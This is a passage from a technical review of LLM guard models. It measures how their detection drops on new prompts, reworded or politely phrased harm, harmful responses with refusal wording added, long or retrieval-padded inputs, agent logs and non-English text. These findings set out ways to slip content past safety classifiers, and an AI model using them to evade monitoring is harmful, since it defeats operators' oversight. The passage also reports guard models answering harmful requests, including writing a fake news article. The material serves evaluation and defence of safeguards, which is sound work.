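| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard caught about nine in ten of the published harmful prompts but only about a third of the 135 new ones. This drop is too large to be due to chance, which could move the second figure by only about eight points. Detection rates for WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 also fell by 30 points or more.

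Granite Guardian 3.2 did only slightly worse on the new prompts, but it started low, catching only half of the published harmful prompts. Young suggests that it may suit services that expect new kinds of attack. It caught more of the new prompts than Qwen3Guard, but it also wrongly flagged about 26% of harmless prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard. Young's finding that smaller models can beat larger ones has the same problem. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 58% of all harmful prompts, compared with 22% for the 8B version, but it also wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3%.

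Even if the drop is real, it does not show that Qwen3Guard had memorised the published prompts, because the new ones also differ in style and subject. Young acknowledges that the results cannot prove contamination. A better test would add new prompts in the same direct style as the published ones. If Qwen3Guard had memorised the published prompts, it should do worse on these additional prompts than on the published ones, but if it depends on openly harmful wording, it should do worse only on the disguised prompts.

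Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. One printed example asks for standard safety advice about which household chemicals people should never mix. It is in the "boundary cases" category, where the models supposedly missed 88% of the harm. In another example, a customer asks for a late refund after a death in the family. A guard model whose taxonomy covers violence, crime and self-harm would be right to call both prompts safe.

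Young reports that the annotators agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.89), which shows that they applied the same rule but not that the guard models' developers would accept it. Young, the paper's only author, warns that the prompts may lean towards styles that seemed likely to succeed. Young also withheld the detailed prompt templates to prevent misuse, which makes the labels hard for others to check. The drop to about a third is therefore good evidence that Qwen3Guard treats these prompts differently, but weaker evidence of how much real harm it would miss.

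### Changed instructions and missing verdicts

Guard models that read text usually expect a template that states the task and the form of the answer. Young ran five of the models on all 1,445 prompts with seven templates, six written for particular models and one generic. Accuracy differed between the best and worst templates by 1.0 percentage point for Qwen3Guard-8B, 1.2 for Granite Guardian 3.3, 3.3 for Llama Guard 3 1B, 6.8 for Nemotron Safety and 20.7 for ShieldGemma-2B. ShieldGemma scored 63.2% with its own template, 48.6% with the generic one and 69.3% with one written for another company's model.

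Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five models across templates but had the largest drop on new prompts. This is evidence against Young's proposal that stability across templates may be a sign of good generalisation. Perhaps Qwen3Guard learned one task so thoroughly that the instruction hardly affects its output. That would help it cope with a badly worded template but not with an unfamiliar prompt.

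General-purpose models can be even more sensitive. Llama-3.1-8B's false positive rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest fell from 97% to 49% when Hu reworded the instruction. Keeping the original wording but swapping the letters of the two answer options lowered the rate to 33%. Some published differences between models may therefore come from the instruction rather than the models.

Young also found that two guard models sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it. Nemotron Safety did this in 13.6% of its outputs and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. In one case, Granite Guardian wrote the fake news article the user had asked for. Young found these outputs with an automatic search for long, conversational text and checked a sample by hand. This probably happens because both models started as general-purpose assistants, and some prompts make them act as assistants again. Hossain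 and colleagues saw something similar after they fine-tuned guard models on ordinary instructions.

Young warns that this turns a safety tool into a source of harmful content. That risk is limited in most systems, because a program reads the guard model's output and the user never sees it. The missing verdict is the larger problem. Young reports that Granite Guardian 3.2 let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts but classified only 49.9% correctly. It apparently gave no readable verdict on more than a third of them. If the operator's program treats a missing verdict as "safe", the filter misses half of the harmful prompts. If the program treats it as "unsafe", the filter catches 87% of them but also blocks about a third of the harmless ones. Guard models that compare the scores of "yes" and "no", or that use a separate classification layer, always return a number, which avoids this problem.

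### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Young's new prompts differ from the published ones in style, subject, author and labelling rules at once. A cleaner method is to train copies of one model on different datasets and test every copy on all the datasets, so that only the training data differ between copies.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained three copies of ARBITER, a guard model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on data from a different source. On each of three test sets, the copy trained on data from the same source had an F1 between 5 and 16 points higher than the other two copies. The gaps were 6 to 20 points for the larger version of LEG, so they are smaller in ARBITER, which is 26 times the size, but still remain.

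The error rates are more informative than F1. Each cell below gives the share of harmful prompts that ARBITER caught, then the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flagged:

| Training data | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 86% / 13% | 84% / 12% | 78% / 3% |
| WildGuardMix | 92% / 38% | 86% / 6% | 88% / 5% |
| ToxicChat | 74% / 13% | 64% / 7% | 90% / 2% |

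On Aegis 2.0, the copy trained on WildGuardMix caught more harmful prompts than the copy trained on Aegis 2.0 itself, but it wrongly flagged almost three times as many harmless ones. It seems to have learned a broader definition of harm, and a higher threshold might recover some of the lost performance. On WildGuardMix, changing the threshold would not fix the performance of the copy trained on ToxicChat. That copy missed 36% of the harmful prompts, compared with 14% for the copy trained on WildGuardMix, at about the same false positive rate. WildGuardMix contains many disguised requests, while ToxicChat's prompts come from real users and probably include fewer of them.

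On ToxicChat, F1 exaggerates the loss. The copy trained on WildGuardMix caught 88% of the toxic prompts and had an F1 score of 68, while the copy trained on ToxicChat caught 90% and scored 82. Fewer than 7% of the prompts are toxic, so the WildGuardMix copy's higher false positive rate (5.2% rather than 2.3%) is enough to lower precision from about 75% to 56%.

These tests are not fully out-of-distribution either. Islam and Surdeanu compared the words of each test prompt with those of every training prompt from the other datasets. About 10% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts had a nearly identical match in WildGuardMix's training data, probably because both datasets reuse older prompt collections. The share was below 3% for the other pairs of datasets. The copies trained on WildGuardMix may therefore score somewhat higher on Aegis 2.0 than they would on entirely new prompts.

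A new topic alone seems to reduce performance less than a new source of prompts. In another experiment, Islam and Surdeanu removed examples labelled with four topics from WildGuardMix's training data and retrained the 86-million-parameter LEG. F1 hardly changed on disinformation, fraud and violence, but fell from 87.3 to 62.2 on copyright violations. A request to reproduce a protected text need not contain any alarming words, so training on other kinds of harm may not help a model detect it. F1 probably held steady on the other three topics because the remaining training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts and followed the same labelling rules.

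Reasoning before the verdict gives a small and uneven improvement. ARBITER first writes a short argument that the prompt is harmless, then one that it is harmful, and then compares the two. This is meant to stop it from settling too early on one reading of an ambiguous prompt. Islam and colleagues compared it with versions of the same model trained without reasoning. On data from other sources, ARBITER's F1 was higher in five of six comparisons and lower in one, with an average gain of 1.5 points. It took 0.66 seconds per prompt, while a guard model without reasoning took 0.07.

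The training method mattered as much as the reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token of the target answer equally, so a long argument can influence training more than the single word that gives the verdict. Islam and colleagues averaged the error separately for each part of the answer and weighted the verdict ten times as heavily as the reasoning. Without this change, the version with two arguments usually did worse than the version with no reasoning.

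### Verdicts that change with the wording

Datasets from different sources contain different requests, so a drop in accuracy can come from the subject matter as well as the wording. Rewording the same text isolates the effect of wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this on responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about social groups. A small language model rewrote each response several times, then discarded any version it judged to have a different meaning. Six guard models scored the originals and the paraphrases from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

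The researchers counted how many originals changed label in at least one paraphrase:

| Score of the original | Share that changed label, range over six models |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 (confidently unsafe) | 36–75% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 (ambiguous) | 24–83% |
| 0.75 to 1 (confidently safe) | 0.1–0.8% |

Rewording changed verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" far more often than the reverse. For example, Llama Guard 3 8B gave a safety score of 0.26 to a statement that people with mental disabilities should live apart from the rest of society. The score rose to 0.87 when the same idea was phrased as a recommendation "for their own protection".

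That example also shows why the percentages are uncertain. The polite version adds a motive, so the two versions differ slightly in meaning. Language models may tend to soften hostile text when they rewrite it, in which case some of the changed verdicts are reasonable. Pinneri and Louizos checked their judge on a public set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it called equivalent had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5. Accepting only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but it then recognised fewer than 7% of the true matches.

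The group of confidently unsafe originals also seems to have been small, since rates such as 35.71% and 53.12% match 5 out of 14 and 17 out of 32. The rates are higher than the chance that any single paraphrase changes the label, because one changed label among several paraphrases is enough to count.

Two further sets of paraphrases avoid the problem of the automatic judge because people wrote them. One set contains ways to decline a request. A guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, so it classified the second refusal as unsafe. The word "unsafe" may have been enough to lower the score.

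Rewriting the responses as legal prose, Shakespearean English, melodrama or pirate talk changed the label of between 6% and 49% of those confidently labelled safe, compared with under 1% for ordinary paraphrases. Some of these styles are rare in practice, but the result suggests that the stability of safe verdicts also depends on familiar wording.

Pinneri and Louizos then used the paraphrases for training. They set one target score for all versions of a response and penalised the guard model for departing from it. Suppose five versions score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.33, so training towards it would raise the four low scores because the model mistook one paraphrase for safe. In practice, training towards the mean pushed scores upwards until some models rated no responses as confidently unsafe, and it slightly lowered accuracy on BeaverTails. When most scores are low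 and a few are high, they therefore used the 25th percentile, which is 0.15 in this example.

With this method, the average rate of changed labels fell from 45% to 25% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 28% to 9% for the larger Granite Guardian. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by about two points for both. The improvement only partly carried over to the four unusual styles. Responses confidently labelled unsafe changed label less often in all six models, but those confidently labelled safe changed more often in three of them.

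### Alarming words and polite harm

A surface cue is a feature of the wording that often accompanies harm or safety in the training data but does not itself make a text harmful or safe. A guard model that relies on such cues will flag harmless text that contains alarming words and miss harmful text that lacks them. Names of social groups can also act as surface cues.

XSTest measures false alarms with harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and OR-Bench tests for unnecessary refusals. The same architecture can do well or badly on XSTest depending on its training data. The 304-million-parameter LEG wrongly flagged 22.0% of the harmless prompts after training on Aegis 2.0, 11.2% after ToxicChat and 1.6% after WildGuardMix. For the 86-million-parameter version, the rates were 40.0%, 6.8% and 5.6%, in the same order. ARBITER, trained on WildGuardMix, wrongly flagged 4.8% while catching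 97% of the harmful prompts. WildGuardMix probably helps because it includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, so a model cannot classify its training examples by alarming words alone.

Islam and Surdeanu hid the words that LEG had marked as unsafe, and the results support this explanation. On Aegis 2.0's test prompts, hiding the top three words cut F1 by 50 points for the larger model trained on Aegis 2.0 and by 35 points for the one trained on WildGuardMix. The model trained on WildGuardMix still depended heavily on a few words, but less than the one trained on Aegis 2.0.

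A low false positive rate on XSTest does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere. The ARBITER copy that flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts also flagged 38% of those in Aegis 2.0. XSTest checks for one known mistake, which WildGuardMix's design accounts for, while many of the disagreements on Aegis 2.0 probably concern borderline requests.

Other kinds of safety systems also rely on alarming words. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that simple classifiers trained on a language model's activations flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) applied a stricter test to a general-purpose reasoning model with safety training, pairing each of 150 harmful prompts with a generated harmless one that kept the same sensitive words. The model refused 98.7% of the harmful prompts and 94.7% of the harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. XSTest alone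 cannot show this as directly, because its harmless prompts are not rewrites of a model's own test items.

Misses on politely worded harm are harder to measure because there is no equally standard test for them. Young's new prompts and the softened paraphrases both point to the problem, though there are reservations about their labels and meaning. Hu offers some further evidence from general-purpose models. OLMo-2-7B missed 16% of the harmful prompts in XSTest but 72% of the toxic statements in ToxiGen, many of which contain no slur. Gemma-2-9B shows that a model can catch politely stated harm, since it missed only 2% of the toxic ToxiGen statements, but it also wrongly flagged 33% of the harmless ones.

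Cues can also signal safety. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) traced one such cue, refusal wording, to the training data. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "harmless". More than 99% of the refusals in GuardReasoner's training data have the same label. The individual labels may all be correct, since an AI system that refuses usually supplies nothing harmful. But the data contain almost no responses with both refusal wording and harmful content, so a guard model can learn to treat the wording itself as a sign of safety.

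Adding refusal wording to the harmful responses in WildGuard's own test set changed the model's verdict to "harmless" for 38% of them. Adding unrelated sentences had this effect on fewer than 1%. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard showed the same weakness to a lesser degree, and within each family the smaller model was generally more affected.

Two guard models trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it changed only about 5% of their verdicts, close to their rates for unrelated sentences. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that explain a danger, offer other help or change the subject, as well as some that simply refuse, so its safe responses have less wording in common. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the synthetic responses caused the low rate.

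Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining. They identified the components of each network that contributed most to the mistaken verdicts and switched them off, removing between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they examined. Across seven guard models, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while average F1 on unmodified responses fell by only 0.3 points. The models still recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before, so the shortcut does not seem necessary for recognising them.

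An operator can test for reliance on such cues by writing pairs of texts that share their striking words but differ in meaning, and pairs that share their meaning but differ in tone. A guard model that classifies texts by meaning should give the two texts different verdicts in the first kind of pair and the same verdict in the second. People should check the pairs, because the automatic judge in the paraphrase study accepted many paraphrases that changed the meaning.

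## Conversations, agent logs and other input formats

A harm can also reach a guard model in a different format, with the evidence arranged differently. Suppose a shop's AI system gives a stranger a customer's home address. Depending on where the operator places the guard model, it might see any of these:

| Format | What the guard model reads | What the format shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
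| Direct request | "What is Maria Lopez's home address?" | What the user wants | Whether the AI system complied |
| Response | "She lives at 14 Mill Lane." | What the AI system disclosed | Whether the user had a right to know |
| Conversation | The user asks for her town, then her street, then her house number | How the details add up | The harm, if the guard model checks one message at a time |
| Agent log | The user asks for a delivery list, and the agent emails the whole customer table to an outside address | What the agent did and what its tools returned | One harmful step among many routine ones |
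| Messages between agents | One agent finds the address, a second sees that it is confidential but passes it on, and a third sends it | Which agent had which information | The error, if the guard model reads only one agent's messages |

The last two formats may contain no harmful language. Sending a file, for example, is an ordinary operation, but it is a violation if the recipient isn't allowed to have the file. *AdaGuard* (2026) illustrates this with two logs that have the same request, tool call and delivery but get different verdicts because the operators' policies differ.

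### Guard models on agent logs

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 1,000 agent logs, 497 of them unsafe. A language model wrote the logs, including the tools' replies, and human reviewers checked them all. The logs average nine turns and about 4,000 tokens, and in some of them a risk introduced early takes effect several turns later. The guard model reads the whole log and gives one verdict. The third column below is calculated from the published precision and recall.

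| Model | Unsafe logs caught | Safe logs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.4% | under 1% | 0.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 3.8% | under 1% | 7.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 30.9% | about 17% | 41.7 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 88.9% | about 61% | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (general-purpose) | 71.0% | about 18% | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.4 (general-purpose) | 87.1% | about 40% | 76.7 |
| A program that flags everything | 100% | 100% | 66.4 |

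Qwen3Guard flagged about five of the 1,000 logs, and only two of those were unsafe. AgentDoG, a guard model made for agent logs (*AgentDoG*, 2026), caught most of the unsafe ones but also flagged six in ten of the safe ones. Its accuracy was 91.8% on R-Judge, an older test with much shorter logs, and 64.0% on ATBench. GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 90.8% to 69.0%, so ATBench is harder in general, but training on agent logs did not prevent AgentDoG's drop.

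Models seem to identify risks from users better than risks from tools. Li and colleagues asked them to name the source of the risk in each unsafe log. GPT-5.4 was correct in 73.8% of cases where the user had given a malicious instruction, but almost never when the tool was malicious. AgentDoG was correct in 24% of the malicious-tool cases.

Specialised guards for agents that operate a computer outperformed existing guards in one study but had mixed results in another. In *BraveGuard* (2026), existing guard models classified 38.8% of agent logs correctly on average, while guard models trained on such logs reached 82.4%. *OSGuard* (2026) compares DeAction, a specialised guard that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same model given an ordinary instruction. DeAction did better on standard computer tasks, but it classified only 35.2% of explicitly unsafe actions correctly, compared with 57.1%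 for Claude with the ordinary instruction.

### Logs and conversations with a policy

Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, paired web agent logs with written policies. In one example, a shopping agent may not buy alcohol, more than one cake, or goods worth over $200 in total. No single click breaks the spending limit, so the guard model has to add up the purchases. Their test, PolicyGuardBench, has 59,997 pairs made from 733 logs and 2,195 policies. In 42.4% of the pairs, the agent violated the policy.

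Llama Guard 2 flagged almost nothing on this test and had an F1 of 0.2 out of 100. Llama Guard 3 flagged almost everything and had an F1 of 59.5. Neither could tell violations from permitted behaviour, so the 59-point difference doesn't show that Llama Guard 3 is the better detector. Wen and colleagues' own guard model, PolicyGuard-4B, scored 87.6, and the general-purpose Gemma 3 12B scored 87.7 with no special training. When the researchers left one type of website out of PolicyGuard-4B's training data, its accuracy on that type averaged 90.8%, compared with 93.3% on familiar types.

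A guard model that reads only finished logs can't stop a purchase, so Wen and colleagues also tested models on just the first few steps. PolicyGuard-4B was 91.0% accurate after one step and 81.9% after five. They suggest that the first action often reveals what the agent will go on to do. A simpler explanation is that few rules have been broken after one step, so "no violation" is nearly always right. Llama 3.2 3B, which rarely flags anything, was 90.9% accurate after one step and 56.9% after five.

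DynaBench, the test that Hoover and colleagues built for DynaGuard, contains 543 conversations between a user and a business's AI system, each paired with a policy. A typical policy has ten rules, and a typical conversation has three turns. Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 13.1, WildGuard scored 20.9 and ShieldGemma scored 38.2.

### Training on several versions of one case

*UniGuard* describes an attempt to replace these specialised models with a single small one. Its developers took 1,000 cases from WildGuard's data, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. A language model with its safety training removed then wrote safe and unsafe versions of conversations, agent logs and multi-agent logs based on each case. Together with the original prompts and responses, these made up 8,482 training samples, about 70% of them logs.

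The developers started from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. For each version *i* of a case, the model produces probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", along with a list of 256 numbers, z_i, that represents the text. Training minimises the sum of three losses, each averaged over a batch.

The classification loss is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability:

L_class = −log p_i(correct label)

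The contrastive loss pulls together versions of the same case that have the same label, and pushes all other versions away:

L_contrast = −log [ exp(z_i · z_p / 0.07) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / 0.07) ]

Here z_i · z_p measures how similar version *i* is to its partner *p*, and the sum covers every other version in the batch. A batch has 16 pairs, so each version has one partner and 30 others that the model must distinguish it from. If its similarity is 0.8 to the partner and 0.5 to each of the others, the loss is 0.35. If the similarity to the partner falls to 0.6, the loss rises to 2.10.

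The calibration loss compares the model's confidence in its verdict, c_i, with r_i, the probability it gives to the correct label on the partner version:

L_cal = 0.2 × max(0, c_i − r_i − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r_i − c_i − 0.05)²

If the model is 95% confident but r_i is 0.60, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. If the two values are swapped, the penalty is 0.009. The developers penalise overconfidence twice as heavily because an operator may act automatically on a confident mistake but can send an unsure verdict to a person for review.

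The total loss is L_class + 0.3 × L_contrast + L_cal. The F1 scores after training were:

| Model | Made for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Prompts and responses | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | Several formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | Agent logs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | Web agents' logs with policies | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
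| DynaGuard (4B) | Conversations with policies | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

UniGuard gained 56.57, 60.52 and 18.26 points over its starting model. On eight tests of ordinary prompts and responses, it lost 0.35 points on average and about one point at most. PolicyGuard leads on its own test but misses nearly everything on ATBench, which is why a single model would be useful.

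### How much UniGuard's gains show

The starting model flagged almost nothing in agent logs, so large gains are easy. A program that flags everything gets an F1 of 66.4 on ATBench, the same as UniGuard, and 59.5 on PolicyGuardBench. UniGuard's F1 therefore doesn't show that it can tell safe logs from unsafe ones. There is some other evidence that it can, because its F1 was 75.0 on the 73% of ATBench logs where its confidence passed a threshold chosen in advance.

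Much of the improvement came from the training data rather than the new losses. Training with the classification loss alone raised the average over the three tests from 23.6 to 55.7, and adding the contrastive and calibration losses raised it to 68.7. The contrastive loss accounts for this second gain. The calibration loss hardly changed F1, but it cut the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) on ATBench from 26.4 points to 7.9. Versions of UniGuard with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored about the same as the small one.

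The different versions of a "case" can have little in common. One published example starts from harmless advice on giving a presentation at work. In the agent log, the agent deletes all the user's presentation files. In the multi-agent log, one agent ignores a warning that the meeting data are confidential. In the conversation, the AI system advises the user to hide a product's bias from investors. All three are labelled unsafe, so the contrastive loss trains the model to represent three different harms as similar because they share a starting topic. This may help the model ignore format, but it does not train it to recognise the same harm in different formats.

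UniGuard's training logs also cover 14 types of failure that closely match ATBench's own 14, so the test logs have a new layout but familiar types of failure. The other two tests change the policy as well as the format. But DynaBench consists of conversations, a format UniGuard trained on, so it mainly tests whether the model can follow a policy. Adding examples with policies to the training data raised the PolicyGuardBench score to 70.3 but barely affected the ATBench score.

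Comparisons with other models are uncertain too. *UniGuard* reports a score of 63.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on PolicyGuardBench, while Wen and colleagues measured 86.8 for the older Claude Sonnet 4. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so the instructions probably differed. DynaGuard-4B's score on DynaBench is 75.5 in *UniGuard* and 69.9 in *LPG*. *LPG* also warns that DynaGuard has probably overfitted to the wording of DynaBench's policies.

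### Long conversations

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) isolated the effect of input length by keeping the harm and the policy fixed and changing only the surrounding text. It placed short harmful and harmless texts inside neutral Wikipedia passages, making inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. It tested 15 guard models, counting the strict and loose settings of two Qwen3Guard models separately. With the strict settings, average recall fell from 76.0% on the shortest inputs to 25.1% on the longest. The share of harmless inputs classified correctly hardly changed, so most of the models were not simply guessing.

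To test whether length itself was the problem, they also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text, and recall fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Most of the loss therefore comes from the harmful text making up a smaller share of longer inputs. In the six models examined more closely, attention to the harmful text from the position where the model forms its verdict was three to five times lower in the longest inputs than in the shortest.

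Recall on longer inputs varied widely between models. WildGuard's fell from 76% at about 1,000 words to 14% at about 4,000, while gpt-oss-safeguard's was still 69% at the maximum length. With real chatbot conversations as filler, average recall for the six models fell from 68.7% to 27.3%. The filler was unrelated to the harm, whereas earlier turns in a real conversation may help to reveal it.

Hoover and colleagues found that the general-purpose Qwen3-8B's accuracy on DynaBench fell below 50% for conversations longer than six turns. DynaGuard-8B, which they trained from Qwen3-8B, stayed above 50% up to 13 turns, the longest in the test. Training on conversations therefore seems to help, although DynaBench probably has few conversations that long.

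### Retrieved documents

Many AI systems search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added five harmless Wikipedia extracts to each of 6,795 harmful requests. Across three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose models, this changed 10.9% of verdicts on requests, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, in 24% of cases. Verdicts on responses changed in 8.4% of cases.

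A single document caused most of the changes, and adding more, up to ten, had little further effect on most of the models. Dilution would produce a more gradual decline, so the unfamiliar layout of documents followed by a question may be part of the problem. More reasoning, or an instruction explaining the added context, helped only slightly. An operator can avoid the problem for requests by checking the user's question before adding the documents.

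### Checking a long input in pieces

Chen and colleagues reduced dilution by splitting long inputs into chunks of 64 to 512 words and flagging the whole input if any chunk was unsafe. They chose the chunk size for each guard model and input length, and left inputs whole where splitting did not help. On their own test, average F1 for six guard models rose from 64.9 to 82.0. Recall rose from 65.0% to 81.3% on a set of attacks that hide a harmful request in a long prompt.

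As with streaming guard models, more checks mean more false alarms. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a guard model checks logs one tool call at a time, with about 15 calls per log. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless calls, and these errors were independent, it would flag 26% of harmless logs (1 − 0.98^15). The guard model therefore reviews each suspected violation a second time before flagging the log.

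Splitting also removes context that the guard model may need to classify a chunk correctly. If one chunk contains only Maria Lopez's house number, the guard model's input doesn't show that the user already knows her street.

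## Other languages, dialects and the groups a text mentions

WildGuard was fine-tuned to detect harm using English examples, but it also detects much of the harmful text in Spanish and Chinese because its foundation model was pretrained on text in many languages. During pretraining, giving a Spanish sentence and its English translation similar activations lets a model use what it learns from one language to predict words in the other. Fine-tuning on English examples then teaches the guard model which activations indicate harm. A harmful Spanish sentence often produces activations close enough to those of its English translation to be classified the same way.

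Transfer between languages works less well for languages that make up little of the pretraining text, and it can be partial. *ToxiFrench* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned mainly on French that recognised an Italian sentence as a call to violence. The sentence said that "sodomites" should be killed, but the model named paedophiles as the target.

### Scores by language

The most widely used multilingual test comes from de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *RTP-LX*. It has about 1,100 toxic prompts in each of 28 languages, most of them adapted from English web text. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, trained guard models on 17 languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Thai. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these F1 scores on RTP-LX prompts:

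| Language | WildGuard (7B) | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | PolyGuard (7B) | Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | Qwen3Guard (8B), loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.9 | 50.0 | 91.2 | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Chinese | 80.6 | 47.4 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 62.4 |
| Spanish | 80.3 | 48.3 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 77.4 |
| Russian | 63.9 | 48.9 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 68.0 |
| Japanese | 53.1 | 49.2 | 90.2 | 91.3 | 53.9 |
| Indonesian | 41.5 | 50.7 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 54.9 |
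| Arabic | 17.3 | 46.6 | 84.9 | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| Average of the languages not listed separately | 37.5 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 83.9 | 43.9 |

Nearly all the prompts are toxic, so these scores mostly measure recall, and a program that flagged everything would score very well. If WildGuard raised no false alarms, its F1 of 17.3 in Arabic would mean that it caught about one toxic prompt in ten, compared with almost nine in ten in English.

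Llama Guard 3's scores are low but about the same in every language, including several outside the eight that *PL-Guard* (2025) lists as supported, so it seems to transfer well between languages. The scores are probably low because its hazard categories don't cover ordinary swearing and insults.

Qwen3Guard's loose setting, which counts "controversial" texts as safe, scores 17 points lower than its strict setting in English, 37 points lower in Japanese and 45 points lower in Arabic. An operator who chose the loose setting because it suited English traffic could miss most of the toxic prompts in Arabic.

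Thirteen of Qwen3Guard's 119 languages and dialects account for over 94% of its training data. Its developers translated safety data into only 15 additional languages, so its performance in most of the 119 probably depends on transfer from pretraining. More training data in a language doesn't guarantee a higher score. Indonesian has a larger share of the data than Arabic or Japanese, yet Qwen3Guard scores at least 13 points lower on Indonesian than on either. PolyGuard, whose 17 languages don't include Indonesian, scores almost the same as Qwen3Guard on it. The low scores may be partly due to the Indonesian test items, for example if fewer of them are toxic.

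*Shieldstral* averages scores on RTP-LX and PolyGuard's test. On prompts, the model's F1 is 91.4 in English, 86.8 in Spanish, 83.0 in Japanese, 77.9 in Arabic and 55.5 in Indonesian. PolyGuard's test has no Indonesian items, so the Indonesian figure must come from RTP-LX alone and isn't comparable with the others. Comparisons between models in the same language are safer. In the languages not listed separately, Shieldstral averages 68.7, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, which is only slightly larger, averages 83.7.

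Shieldstral shows no such drop on responses, scoring 88.4 in English and 88.5 in those other languages. RTP-LX's responses may be easier to classify, since GPT-4 wrote the toxic ones and the translators wrote harmless ones meant to score as low as possible in every category of harm.

### Text that mixes languages

Many people switch languages within a sentence. Kumar and colleagues tested guard models on harmful requests in English and on versions that mixed several languages. PolyGuard's F1 fell from 94.1 on the English requests to 88.6 on the mixed versions. MD Judge, which was trained mainly on English, fell from 91.2 to 50.0, while Llama Guard 3 stayed at about 80.

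Mixed text can still be easier than a full translation. On the first version of Nvidia's Aegis test, MD Judge scored 83.0 in English, 74.1 on mixed text and 42.5 on translations. The mixed versions probably keep enough English words for the model to recognise the harm. The model loses this advantage when a sentence contains little of any language it handles well, and switching between languages may also produce word sequences that were rare in pretraining.

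### What translated tests hide

Most of PolyGuard's 1.91 million training samples are machine translations of WildGuardMix, with the English labels carried over. The other 430,000 or so come from real conversations with chatbots in many languages. The researchers trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on each part separately:

| Training data | F1 on PolyGuard's translated test | Average F1 on four other multilingual test sets | Average recall on eight sets of harmful text |
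|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Real conversations only | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

On a test translated from the same English source as its training data, WildGuardMix, the model trained on translations scored 20 points higher than the model trained on real conversations. On the other tests the two models did equally well, although the one trained on real conversations had less than a third as much data. Part of the gap comes from differences in subject matter and labelling rules. WildGuardMix's harmful items are mostly about crime and hate, while those in the real conversations are mostly sexual.

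PolyGuard also did worse on some text from other sources. It caught only 46% of toxic tweets in Thai, one of its 17 languages, but 65% of toxic items in a set in Ukrainian, which is not one of them. A language's presence in the training data is therefore a poor guide to performance on real posts in that language.

A translated test covers the same subjects as the original, so it can miss harms that English sources lack. To find such harms, de Wynter and colleagues added 50 to 100 prompts per language to RTP-LX that had to be offensive within the local culture, hard to translate into English and free of openly toxic words. They give the example of a question about a monarch's role, which looks harmless but can lead to answers that are offensive or even illegal in Thailand. Translators adapted the other prompts from English and could replace American references with local ones. A list of toxic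 words caught about 24% of RTP-LX's toxic prompts overall, and its rate was about eight percentage points lower on the culturally specific prompts than on the adapted ones.

Ten models in the same study, most of them general-purpose, detected violence and sexual content much better than bias or microaggressions (subtle slights against a group). Their agreement with human annotators was up to about 10% lower in the languages with the least online data than in those with the most.

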